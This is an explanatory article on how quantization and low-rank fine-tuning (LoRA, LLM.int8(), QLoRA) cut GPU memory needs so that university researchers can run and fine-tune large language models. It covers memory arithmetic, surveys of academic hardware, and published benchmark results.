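# How quantization and low-rank fine-tuning let university researchers work on large language models

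## Why models of 10 to 65 billion parameters did not fit on university GPUs

Quantization and low-rank fine-tuning reduce the memory that a large language model needs on a graphics card. Quantization stores each of the model's numbers in fewer bits. Low-rank fine-tuning leaves those numbers unchanged and trains a much smaller set of new ones alongside them. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers published working versions of both, and then a combination called QLoRA. These let a person with one graphics card run and retrain models that had previously needed several cards or machines.

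University researchers typically have a handful of such cards each. Some work on AI safety and want to study what a model computes internally or how further training changes its behaviour. To do this, they need to load the model's weights somewhere they can read and change them.

### What takes up the memory

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. It does so using learned numbers called parameters or weights. "65B" in a model's name means it has 65 billion of them. The weights form large matrices, stacked in layers. Each layer takes the vector of numbers that represents a token, multiplies it by the layer's matrices and passes a new vector to the next layer. These vectors are the model's hidden states.

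A GPU (graphics processing unit, the main chip on a graphics card) is very fast at this kind of multiplication. The weights must be in the GPU's own memory when it uses them. Buyers cannot add more memory to the card, and a program that needs more than the card has normally stops with an error.

Precision is the number of bits that the computer spends on each weight. Sixteen is the usual starting point, and since eight bits make a byte, a 16-bit weight takes up two bytes. The sum is short:

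memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A 65B model at 16 bits therefore needs 65 × 16 ÷ 8 = 130 GB for its weights alone. The table shows the same calculation for three common model sizes. The figure in brackets is the smallest of the usual card sizes (24, 48 and 80 GB) that could hold the weights on a single card.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | 26 GB (48 GB card) | 13 GB (24 GB card) | 6.5 GB (24 GB card) |
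| 33B | 66 GB (80 GB card) | 33 GB (48 GB card) | 16.5 GB (24 GB card) |
| 65B | 130 GB (none) | 65 GB (80 GB card) | 32.5 GB (48 GB card) |

Inference means running a trained model without changing its weights. For inference at 16 bits, without quantization, a 13B model fitted on a 48 GB card and a 33B model on an 80 GB card. The 13B model needed only 2 GB more than a 24 GB card could hold. No single card could hold the 65B model. Lower precision let each model fit on a cheaper card, and at 4 bits the 65B model fitted on a 48 GB card.

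These figures are minimums. The card also has to hold the hidden states, which take more room as the text gets longer, and the extra numbers needed to convert quantized weights back. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Washington, lists a 4-bit version of the 7B LLaMA model at 5,048 MB, compared with the 3,500 MB calculated above. It lists its own 33B and 65B chatbots at 21 and 41 GB. Both still fit on the cards in the table, but with much less memory to spare than calculated.

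A researcher with several cards in one machine can also split a model across them, for example by putting the first half of the layers on one card and the second half on another. Two 80 GB cards hold a 65B model at 16 bits with 30 GB left over. Four 48 GB cards also hold it. Four 24 GB cards have 96 GB in total, which is enough for the 33B model but not the 65B.

### Why training needs about six times as much

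Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it needs far more memory than inference. Dettmers and colleagues report that ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of a 65B LLaMA model takes more than 780 GB. That works out to about 12 bytes per parameter, compared with 2 for inference.

The extra bytes come from the way training works. The program runs a batch of text through the model and measures the error of its predictions. It then works backwards through the layers and computes a gradient for every weight: a number that gives the direction and the rate at which the error would change if that weight changed. A second piece of software, the optimizer, turns gradients into updates. The usual optimizer for language models, Adam, does not act on the latest gradient g alone. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient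 and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then moves the weight w by an amount proportional to m ÷ √v (leaving aside a small correction for the first steps). The constants β₁ and β₂ are just below 1, so m and v change slowly. A weight whose gradients keep the same sign takes larger steps than one whose gradients often change sign. Both m and v must be stored between steps for all 65 billion weights.

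Twelve bytes is what results from 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 4 for each of the two averages, which programs commonly keep at 32 bits because small updates vanish in rounding otherwise. Other set-ups need more. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022), in *PETALS*, put full fine-tuning of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM with Adam at almost 3 TB, or 16 to 17 bytes per parameter. A further 4 bytes for a 32-bit master copy of each weight would account for most of the difference. So 12 is a reasonable lower figure, and at that rate the three models need:

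- 156 GB for 13B
- 396 GB for 33B
- 780 GB for 65B

No single card has nearly enough memory for even the first of these. The largest machine that most university groups could hope to use was a server with eight 80 GB cards, or 640 GB in total. Full fine-tuning of a 65B model would have taken ten such cards in at least two linked machines, plus memory for the hidden states, which the backward pass needs again. QLoRA later reduced the memory needed to fine-tune a 65B model to under 48 GB.

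*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a Brown University benchmark, measured how long well-known smaller models would take to train from scratch on typical academic hardware. Training from scratch updates every weight, so its memory needs resemble those of full fine-tuning. With 16-bit mixed precision, the 6.9B model Pythia would not train on any single card tested, including an 80 GB H100, even when part of the data was moved to the computer's ordinary memory and one text was processed at a time. (At 12 bytes per parameter, 6.9B parameters need 83 GB.) The model would run on two 80 GB A100 cards, but the full training would take 488 days.

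Adding GPUs did not help by itself, because by default each one keeps a full copy of the weights, gradients and averages. The 2.8B version of Pythia could not be trained this way even on eight H100s. The Brown group was able to train it once they used methods that save memory, such as splitting a single copy across the GPUs.

### What university researchers had

The same group had first surveyed academics about what hardware they could use. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions responded over three weeks in April 2024, about 60% of them PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days, and Khandelwal and colleagues took 1 to 8 GPUs as the common range. The most popular cards were the first three in this table. About 10% of respondents also had access to the newer H100.

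| Card | Memory | Price, September 2024 | Largest of the three models at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | $1,300 (resale) | none |
| A6000 | 48 GB | $4,800 | 13B |
| A100 | 80 GB | $19,000 | 33B |
| H100 | 80 GB | $30,000 | 33B |

The A100 cost more than four times as much per gigabyte of memory as a second-hand RTX 3090. Ten A100s for a 65B fine-tuning run would have cost $190,000, not including the server.

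Few respondents could rent GPUs instead, because 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The Brown group thought this made financial sense, since a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. About 41% reported that their cluster did not support running a job across several machines, which one respondent called "a bummer for fitting any greater than 7B-parameter models". Others described waiting two or three days for a free GPU. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop with four RTX 3090s.

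The survey's percentages are rough because the sample was only fifty people, who chose to respond to an invitation spread by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Researchers who felt short of hardware may have been more likely to answer, and those with no GPUs may never have seen the invitation. The survey also came a year after QLoRA, so it describes the kind of hardware on which people used these methods, and only indirectly what they had in 2021.

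A larger survey from that earlier date covers researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models come from. Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023), in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, collected 312 responses in July 2021, about a quarter of them from industry. Of the 229 people who reported how many GPUs they had, 62% had fewer than eight. Among all respondents, 57.4% had been unable to run an experiment important to one of their projects in the previous year because they lacked computing power.

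Fifteen people with more than 100 GPUs each accounted for 85.6% of all the GPUs in the survey. A few very well-equipped respondents produced most of the difference between academia and industry, and Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant gap when they compared the groups pair by pair. The later survey asked a different question from the earlier one, namely how long a person could use a given number of cards and of which type, so we cannot tell from the modest numbers in both whether access improved in between.

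Evidence after 2024 comes mostly from people's reports of the hardware they used. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 229 first authors, mostly academics, between September and December 2024. Most of their projects had used 1 to 8 GPUs. The study also examined accepted conference papers, where the median was four. These figures measure how many GPUs researchers used, and a researcher who can get only four will design a project that fits on four.

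In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) extended the count to 13,921 papers from the main NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among papers that reported how many GPUs they used, the share using one or two fell from 49.5% to 35.9%, and 11.7% used nine or more in 2025. The A100 had been the most common type since 2023. The median processing speed for 2025 was almost exactly that of four A100s.

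That count includes industry papers, and only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and number of GPUs. The published numbers may also be too low. Where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's answer, 46.4% of authors had used more GPUs than the paper showed. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still relied on the April 2024 access figures of four GPUs and 85% without a cloud budget.

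National supercomputers may change this for some researchers. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) described a British programme that began with supercomputers at Cambridge and Bristol. The government planned to expand the programme twentyfold by 2030. Academics have to share the machines with industry and the public sector.

### Why the weights themselves mattered

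Very large models became downloadable in 2022, when Meta released OPT-175B and BigScience, an international research collaboration, released BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, each needs about 350 GB of memory, or five 80 GB GPUs. In 2023 Meta released LLaMA in sizes of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. These sizes were much closer to what a university group could handle, which is why they are used so often in work on quantized models.

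Instead of downloading a model, researchers could pay to use one through an API (application programming interface). The owner runs the model on its own machines, and the researcher sends and receives text over the internet, so the researcher needs no GPU. This may be enough for a study of how a model answers questions, although Borzunov and colleagues noted that the fees could make some projects unaffordable.

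Researchers cannot probe a model through an API that returns only text, because they need to record the model's hidden states. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to test what information they carry. For example, to test whether a model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones, researchers run a few thousand labelled statements through it, record the hidden states at some layer, and check whether the classifier can recover the labels from them. A text-only API also prevents researchers from altering a hidden state halfway through the computation to see how the answer changes.

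Custom training also requires access to the weights, because a program computes gradients by passing the error back through them. A company may sell fine-tuning as a service, but it chooses which training methods to offer and usually keeps the resulting weights. A researcher who has the weights can choose which of them to train and on what data, then compare the model's hidden states before and after training.

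### Offloading, the older workaround

Offloading already made it possible to run a model larger than the GPU's memory. It keeps the weights in the computer's main memory or on disk and copies them to the GPU one layer at a time. The GPU computes that layer's output, discards the weights and receives the next layer. It therefore needs room for little more than one layer and the hidden states, and the results are the same as if the whole model were on the GPU.

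Copying the weights to the GPU is slow because all of them have to be copied again for every token. The model runs through all its layers to produce one token, and it cannot produce the next until it has that one, because it predicts each token from the text before it. Over a connection of 256 gigabits (32 gigabytes) per second, the faster of two that Borzunov and colleagues considered, copying the 130 GB of a 65B model takes about four seconds. An answer of 200 tokens would therefore take more than 13 minutes, however fast the GPU. For BLOOM, they estimated a best case of 5.5 seconds per token with the weights in ordinary memory and 22 seconds with the weights on disk.

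Offloading is much faster per token when the model processes many tokens together. If a researcher wants the hidden states for a hundred existing texts, the program can copy a layer once and apply it to all of them before copying the next. The same four seconds of copying is then enough for thousands of tokens. Offloading is therefore usable for collecting data for a probe, but nearly useless for conversation or experiments where the model has to write long answers.

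It also assumes that the computer has enough ordinary memory. A 65B model needs 130 GB at 16 bits. The one-card desktop that Khandelwal and colleagues priced at about $1,000 without its GPU had 64 GB, and the two-card version had 128 GB.

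## LoRA, 2021: training a small add-on instead of the whole model

Full fine-tuning takes 12 bytes per parameter, and 10 of those go to the gradient and Adam's two running averages. A weight that never changes needs none of these, so parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes the model and trains only a small set of weights. Google researchers published two ways of doing this before LoRA. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted small adapter layers at two points in every layer of BERT-Large, a model with 330 million parameters. An adapter layer shrinks the vector passing through it from d numbers to a much smaller m, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to the original vector. BERT-Large with adapters scored 80.0 on the language-understanding benchmark GLUE, against 80.4 with full fine-tuning,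 while training 3.6% as many weights per task. The group used four Google Cloud TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained only a few vectors that go in front of the text, as if they were extra words. For the 11B version of Google's T5 model, five such vectors hold only 20,480 numbers. Prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning at that size, the largest, but did worse on the smaller T5 models.

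Both methods have drawbacks when the finished model runs. Adapter layers slow it down because a GPU has to compute them in sequence with the model's own layers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, measured this on GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) with one Quadro RTX 8000 card. For a single text of 128 tokens, adapter layers raised the time from 19.8 milliseconds to between 23.9 and 25.8. The slowdown was only 2 to 3% when the card processed 32 longer texts at once. Trained prompts use up part of the text length the model can handle. LoRA, which Hu and colleagues developed at Microsoft, has neither problem.

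### How the update works

A weight matrix W₀ turns an input vector x into an output vector W₀x. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, full fine-tuning can change all d × k of its numbers. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves W₀ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The output h becomes:

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

The number r is the rank. In the simplest case, r = 1, A is a single row and B is a single column. Multiplying A by x gives one number, which measures how much of a certain pattern the input contains. Multiplying B by that number gives the vector that the update adds to the output. A rank-1 update can therefore respond to one pattern and push the output along one direction. A rank-16 update has 16 patterns and 16 directions.

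For a matrix of 8192 by 8192, the numbers are:

- The frozen matrix has 8192 × 8192 = 67.1 million weights.
- At rank 16, A has 16 × 8192 = 131,072 weights and B has the same number.
- Together they have 262,144 weights, or 0.39% of the number in the frozen matrix.

At the 12 bytes per parameter used for full fine-tuning, training the whole matrix takes 805 MB. With LoRA, the frozen matrix takes 134 MB at 16 bits, and the adapter with its gradients and averages takes about 3 MB. During training, the computer first computes Ax, which is only 16 numbers, and then multiplies B by the result, so it does not have to build the large matrix BA. The number of trained weights is proportional to the rank, so a rank-64 adapter for the same matrix has about a million.

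The constant α sets how strongly the adapter affects the output. Hu and colleagues found that with Adam, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate (the size of the training steps), so they set α to the first rank they tried and did not tune it. Dividing α by the rank r reduces the need to retune the learning rate when the rank changes.

At the start of training, A contains random numbers and B contains only zeros. The product BA is then zero, and the model behaves exactly as it did before anyone added the adapter. Setting both matrices to zero would also achieve this, but then training could not start. To see why, let g be the gradient of the error with respect to h. The gradients for the two matrices are:

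gradient for B = (α/r) g(Ax)ᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r) Bᵀgxᵀ

(The small T means that rows and columns are swapped.) The gradient for each matrix has the other matrix as a factor. If A and B both start at zero, both gradients are zero and neither matrix ever changes. If only B starts at zero, B changes at the first step, and A can change from the second step on.

Starting with A at zero and B random would satisfy the same condition. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu compared the two options at Berkeley in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) and found that the original choice works better on average, probably because it tolerates larger learning rates. Starting from exactly zero is not essential. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) found that non-zero starting values in both matrices made training less sensitive to a learning rate that was too small, and that fine-tuning corrected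 the initial disturbance they caused.

After training, a researcher can compute W₀ + (α/r)BA once and store the result in place of W₀. The merged matrix has the same shape as W₀, so the model runs at its original speed. Subtracting (α/r)BA recovers W₀, and the researcher can then merge a different adapter. Merging makes it awkward to process inputs for several adapters in one batch, because each adapter needs a different merged matrix. The researcher can instead keep the adapters separate, which adds some computation.

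LoRA can adapt any weight matrix. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which updates each token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each vector separately. Hu and colleagues trained adapters only for the attention part, which has four matrices: query, key, value and output. In most experiments they adapted only the query and value matrices. The QLoRA group later found that matching full fine-tuning required adapters on all the linear layers.

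### The GPT-3 experiments

The largest test used GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, on Nvidia V100 cards. The model had to turn questions into database queries (WikiSQL), judge whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), and summarize chat conversations (SAMSum). The first two scores in the table are percentages of correct answers. The third, ROUGE-1, measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a linguist.

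| Method | Trained parameters | WikiSQL | MultiNLI | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175,256 million | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
| Trained prompt vectors | 3.2 million | 63.1 | 88.6 | 48.3 |
| Adapter layers | 7.1 million | 71.9 | 89.8 | 53.0 |
| Adapter layers | 40.1 million | 73.2 | 91.5 | 53.2 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 |
| LoRA | 37.7 million | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 |

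Scores varied between repeated runs by about 0.5 points on WikiSQL, 0.1 on MultiNLI and 0.2 on SAMSum, so LoRA and full fine-tuning were level on WikiSQL and LoRA was ahead on the other two. Full fine-tuning's lower scores there are a little surprising, because it trained every parameter and LoRA trained only 4.7 million. Full fine-tuning may have fitted the training examples too closely, or its settings may have been less well chosen, although Hu and colleagues did tune the learning rate for every method. They also tried two arrangements of adapters at each LoRA size and reported the best validation score, which gives LoRA a slight advantage.

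LoRA also performed well with little training data. With 100 MultiNLI examples, it reached 63.8% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for full fine-tuning and 37.6% for trained prompt vectors. Random guessing would give 33.3%. With 1,000 or 10,000 examples, LoRA and full fine-tuning were within 0.3 points.

Results were similar on smaller models. LoRA averaged 89.0 on GLUE with RoBERTa-Large (355 million parameters) and 91.3 with DeBERTa XXL (1.5 billion), compared with 88.9 and 91.1 for full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues copied the full fine-tuning scores from earlier publications, so small differences between them and LoRA mean little. All of these tasks are also fairly narrow, so they do not measure how well a model can learn a large amount of new knowledge through LoRA.

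LoRA cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 GB at 16 bits each, so nearly all the remaining memory was for the frozen model. The 1.2 TB figure for full fine-tuning is only about 7 bytes per parameter. At 12 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning would need 2.1 TB, and the saving would be sixfold instead of roughly threefold.

The checkpoint, the file that holds the result of training, shrank much more, from 350 GB to about 35 MB with rank-4 adapters on the query and value matrices. GPT-3 has 96 layers and its vectors have 12,288 numbers, so those adapters contain 2 × 2 × 96 × 12,288 × 4 = 18.9 million weights. Training also sped up from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each card, which cut the time per token by about a quarter.

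None of this put GPT-3 within reach of a university, because OpenAI had not released the weights.

### The argument that useful updates have low rank

A matrix in GPT-3's attention layers can have a rank of up to 12,288. Hu and colleagues proposed that the change a matrix needs during fine-tuning has a far lower rank, because the model has already learned most of what the task requires. They took the idea from *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), by Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta at Facebook. These researchers trained only a short list of numbers, then used a fixed random rule to turn them into a change to every weight in the model. With RoBERTa-Large, 207 numbers were enough to reach 90% of the full fine-tuning score on a paraphrase recognition task. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers.

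This supports the idea that fine-tuning needs few adjustable numbers, but it doesn't show that low rank is enough. The threshold was lenient, since a model that scored 85% with full fine-tuning had to reach only 76.5%. More importantly, a random rule with 207 inputs can still produce a high-rank change in each matrix. Few adjustable numbers and low rank are different restrictions, so LoRA had to be tested separately.

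The most direct test was to vary the rank on GPT-3. These are the WikiSQL scores:

| Matrices with adapters | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 68.8 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| Query and value | 73.4 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
| All four | 74.1 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 |

With adapters on the query and value matrices, going from rank 1 to rank 64 raised the number of trained parameters from 4.7 million to 302 million but did not clearly change the score. The choice of matrices mattered more. Rank-64 adapters on the query matrices alone had 32 times as many parameters as rank-1 adapters on both, but scored 3.4 points lower. Scores on MultiNLI also varied little with rank. In a similar test on GPT-2 Medium, the best rank was between 4 and 16, depending on the measure.

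Hu and colleagues then compared a rank-8 adapter with a rank-64 adapter trained on the same model, ordering the directions in each matrix A by strength. The strongest direction was largely the same in both, but most of the others did not match. They concluded that the weaker directions may be mostly noise from training. Two rank-64 adapters that started from different random numbers also shared several directions, while two random matrices shared none.

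A third measurement compared the adapter with the weights it modifies. In the 48th layer, the original query matrix had a strength of 0.32 along the four directions that a rank-4 adapter changed, compared with 0.02 along random directions and 21.67 along the matrix's own four strongest directions. The adapter's change had a strength of 6.91, more than 20 times the original 0.32. From this, Hu and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning mainly amplifies features that the model already has but does not use much. If they are right, this explains why a few directions can be enough.

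The second and third tests examine updates that LoRA had already forced to be low-rank, so they do not show what full fine-tuning would have done. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) later found that full fine-tuning makes high-rank changes, and *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), by Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues at MIT, found that it leaves weight matrices with a different structure. The GPT-3 scores support the more modest claim that, for these tasks, a good low-rank update exists and training can find it. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to work everywhere. Their counterexample was a task in a different language from the one used in pretraining, where retraining all the weights could well do better.

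### What LoRA saves and what it does not

LoRA does not store gradients or running averages for the frozen weights. Full fine-tuning of a 65B model needs 780 GB, and these values take up 650 GB of it, at 10 bytes per weight. The other 130 GB is the model itself at 16 bits per weight, which LoRA does not reduce.

The adapter adds little. Dettmers and colleagues describe an adapter with 0.2% as many weights as the model as common. At 12 bytes for each of these trained weights, the totals are:

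| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Cards needed for LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | 156 GB | 26.3 GB | one with 48 GB |
| 33B | 396 GB | 66.8 GB | one with 80 GB |
| 65B | 780 GB | 131.6 GB | two with 80 GB |

LoRA alone therefore cut the number of 80 GB cards needed to fine-tune a 65B model from ten to two, but two A100s still cost $38,000 at 2024 prices.

The totals leave out the hidden states, which LoRA still has to keep because the error signal must pass back through the frozen later layers to reach an adapter in an early one. For a 7B LLaMA model processing one text at a time, Dettmers and colleagues reported that the gradients passing between layers took 567 MB and the adapter weights only 26 MB, so making the adapter smaller would have saved very little. Gradient checkpointing, which discards most intermediate results and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them, reduced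 the 567 MB to about 18 MB per text.

The same arithmetic applies to newer models. Isambard's *LLM Fine-tuning*, a tutorial for users of the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, covers Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning needs about 128 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, because the set-up includes a 32-bit master copy of each weight. LoRA needs about 17 GB. Neither figure includes the memory for hidden states.

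### Training and sharing many variants

An experiment on fine-tuning usually needs more than one fine-tuned model. To test whether some training data makes a model less honest, for example, a lab would want to train it on that data and on harmless data, and repeat both with several random starting points to see how much the results vary. If the experiment needs 20 versions of a 65B model, full fine-tuning produces 20 files of 130 GB each, or 2.6 TB in total. With LoRA, the lab stores the 130 GB model once and adds 20 adapters of about 260 MB each, which take up about 5.2 GB together.

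For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 versions would take 354 GB instead of 35 TB.

Separate adapters also make the versions quicker to compare. The lab can keep the frozen model in GPU memory and swap only the adapter. Turning the adapter off restores the original model, so a researcher can record hidden states from both the original and fine-tuned models without loading a second copy.

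Small files are also easy to publish. Dettmers and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for their QLoRA work and released 32 adapters, covering four sizes of LLaMA and eight datasets. Full copies of the eight 65B versions alone would have taken more than a terabyte at 16 bits. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing supply of LoRA adapters on public sites such as Hugging Face, where researchers share models and data. The meaning of "adapter" has also broadened. *Adapters* (2023), which presents a software library for these methods, uses the word for any method that trains few weights and keeps them modular, including both LoRA and the adapter layers of 2019.

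An adapter can't be used without the model it modifies, so someone who downloads a 260 MB adapter for a 65B model also needs the model's weights and enough GPU memory to load them.

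## LLM.int8(), 2022: halving the memory needed to run a model

LoRA leaves the frozen model at its full size. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, August 2022) showed how to store nearly all of a model's weights in 8 bits with almost no loss of quality. Tim Dettmers, also the first author of QLoRA, was at the University of Washington, and his co-authors worked at Facebook AI Research and Hugging Face. The method helped people with few GPUs, but Dettmers did most of the research as a visitor at Facebook, where he usually ran two or three 1.3B-parameter models at once on 128 GPUs each.

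### Rounding with one scaling constant

Absmax quantization, the simplest way of storing numbers in 8 bits, turns each number into a whole number from −127 to 127. The software finds the largest absolute value in a set of numbers x and chooses a scaling constant s that turns this value into 127:

s = 127 ÷ max|x|

q = round(s × x)

It stores the whole numbers q and the constant s. Dividing q by s gives back roughly the original number.

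The weakness of this method is that one large value sets the scale for all the others. In the vector (0.4, −0.9, 1.2, 60), the largest value is 60, so s is 127 ÷ 60 = 2.12. Without the 60, s would be 127 ÷ 1.2 = 105.8.

| Original value | 0.4 | −0.9 | 1.2 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, with 60 in the vector | 1 | −2 | 3 | 127 |
| Recovered | 0.47 | −0.94 | 1.42 | 60 |
| Stored, without 60 | 42 | −95 | 127 | – |
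| Recovered | 0.397 | −0.898 | 1.2 | – |

With the 60 present, any value between about −0.24 and 0.24 becomes zero. Most values in a hidden state are small, so this rounding loses a lot of information. Dettmers's (2022) blog post *llm int8 and emergent features* gave an example of ten values, one of which was −67. After rounding and recovery, three of the small values were zero, and −0.38, −0.28 and −0.29 had all become −0.53. The average error was 0.12, compared with 0.015 for vectors without such an outlier.

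### How LLM.int8() multiplies

A layer multiplies a matrix of hidden states, X, by a weight matrix, W. X has one row for each token and one column for each dimension. To get each number in the result, the layer multiplies a row of X by a column of W, term by term, and adds up the products.

Storing W in 8 bits is enough to save the memory. LLM.int8() also rounds X to 8 bits, because the fast GPU circuits for multiplying 8-bit whole numbers need both inputs in that form. The problem with large values arises mainly in X.

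The first improvement on plain absmax is vector-wise quantization, which uses a separate scaling constant for each row of X and each column of W. If row i has the constant sᵢ and column j has tⱼ, and q and p are the stored whole numbers, the result is:

Σₕ XᵢₕWₕⱼ ≈ (Σₕ qᵢₕpₕⱼ) ÷ (sᵢtⱼ)

The GPU can add up all the whole-number products and then divide once, because sᵢ and tⱼ are the same for every term in the sum. A large value in one row no longer affects the other rows.

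This is not enough for large language models, because their largest values occur in the same few dimensions for most tokens. Those dimensions are columns of X, so nearly every row contains at least one large value. A separate constant for each column of X would isolate these values, but the terms in each sum would then have different constants, and the GPU could no longer divide just once at the end.

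Dettmers and colleagues therefore split the multiplication in two, which they call mixed-precision decomposition. The full procedure runs each time a layer receives new hidden states:

1. The software finds every column of X that contains a value larger than 6.0 in either direction.
2. It multiplies those columns by the matching rows of W in 16 bits.
3. It quantizes the remaining columns, more than 99.9% of the values, with row and column constants and multiplies them in 8 bits.
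4. It converts the 8-bit result back to 16 bits and adds the two results together.

Suppose the row is again (0.4, −0.9, 1.2, 60) and a column of W is (1, 1, 1, 0). The correct answer is 0.7. Using one constant for the whole row gives 0.945, about a third too high, even though the 60 is multiplied by 0. Handling the 60 separately gives 0.699.

Hugging Face's *A Gentle Introduction to 8-bit Matrix Multiplication for transformers at scale* (2022) shows how to recover the weights for step 2 from the stored 8-bit values, without storing a second, 16-bit copy. The weights used in this step have therefore already been rounded, although the large hidden-state values they multiply keep their 16-bit precision.

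### How well the quantized models performed

Dettmers and colleagues first measured perplexity on C4, a large collection of web text. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each next token:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 12.45 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12.45 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The group tested five Meta models on Nvidia A40 cards.

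| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, no quantization | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8-bit absmax, one constant per matrix | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| 8-bit absmax, vector-wise | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| Row constants and decomposition | 30.76 | 16.19 | 14.65 | 13.25 | 12.46 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

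When both were quantized with plain absmax, the 13B model performed worse than the 1.3B model. Vector-wise scaling recovered less than half of the loss at 13B. The decomposition recovered almost all of the rest, reaching a perplexity of 12.46 even without column constants. Column constants mattered more for the 125M model, where they reduced perplexity from 30.76 to 25.83.

A different rounding rule, zeropoint quantization, also did fairly well. It shifts the values before scaling them, so a set of mostly negative numbers can still use the whole range from −127 to 127. This suits most of the outlier dimensions, which have values of only one sign. With vector-wise scaling, it reached 13.47 at 13B, still about one point worse than the original model.

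The second test ran Meta's OPT models, from 125M to 175B parameters, on four tasks that involve answering common-sense questions and completing text. LLM.int8() matched 16-bit accuracy throughout that range. With vector-wise quantization but no decomposition, the accuracy of the largest models fell to the level of random guessing.

Hugging Face published separate scores for the 175B model. Accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a passage, was 59.2% in 8 bits and 59.3% in 16. The largest gap was on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, where the model scored 71.7% in 8 bits and 72.5% in 16, a difference within the standard error of 1.25 points. Because both versions answered the same questions, falling within that error is a weak test of whether they differ, but the gaps are small anyway. BLOOM-176B also scored about the same in both precisions, and was 0.9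 points better in 8 bits on the word-prediction test LAMBADA.

### The outlier features

To understand why ordinary 8-bit methods failed, Dettmers and colleagues examined ten models: four versions of GPT-2, five Meta models and EleutherAI's GPT-J. They counted a dimension as an outlier feature if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at 6% of the token positions. Other dimensions usually stayed between −3.5 and 3.5. The table shows the Meta models and GPT-J.

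| Model | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Token positions affected | Median value of the most common outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta 125M | 2 | 25% | 22% | −23 |
| Meta 1.3B | 4 | 64% | 47% | −21 |
| Meta 2.7B | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| GPT-J 6B | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| Meta 6.7B | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
| Meta 13B | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

In the 6.7B model, the outliers appeared in every layer and were more than twice as large as in GPT-J. The model produced about 150,000 outlier values for a text of 2,048 tokens, all in the same six dimensions. No model up to 13B had more than seven such dimensions, so the 16-bit part of LLM.int8() needs only about 0.1% more memory.

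The models depend heavily on these few dimensions. When the researchers set them to zero, perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%, which for the 13B model would mean going from 12.45 to between 87 and 137. Zeroing seven random dimensions instead raised perplexity by only 0.1%. The outliers also affected attention, where a model assigns tokens weights that add up to 100%. Without the outliers, the largest weight fell from about 40% to about 20% on average.

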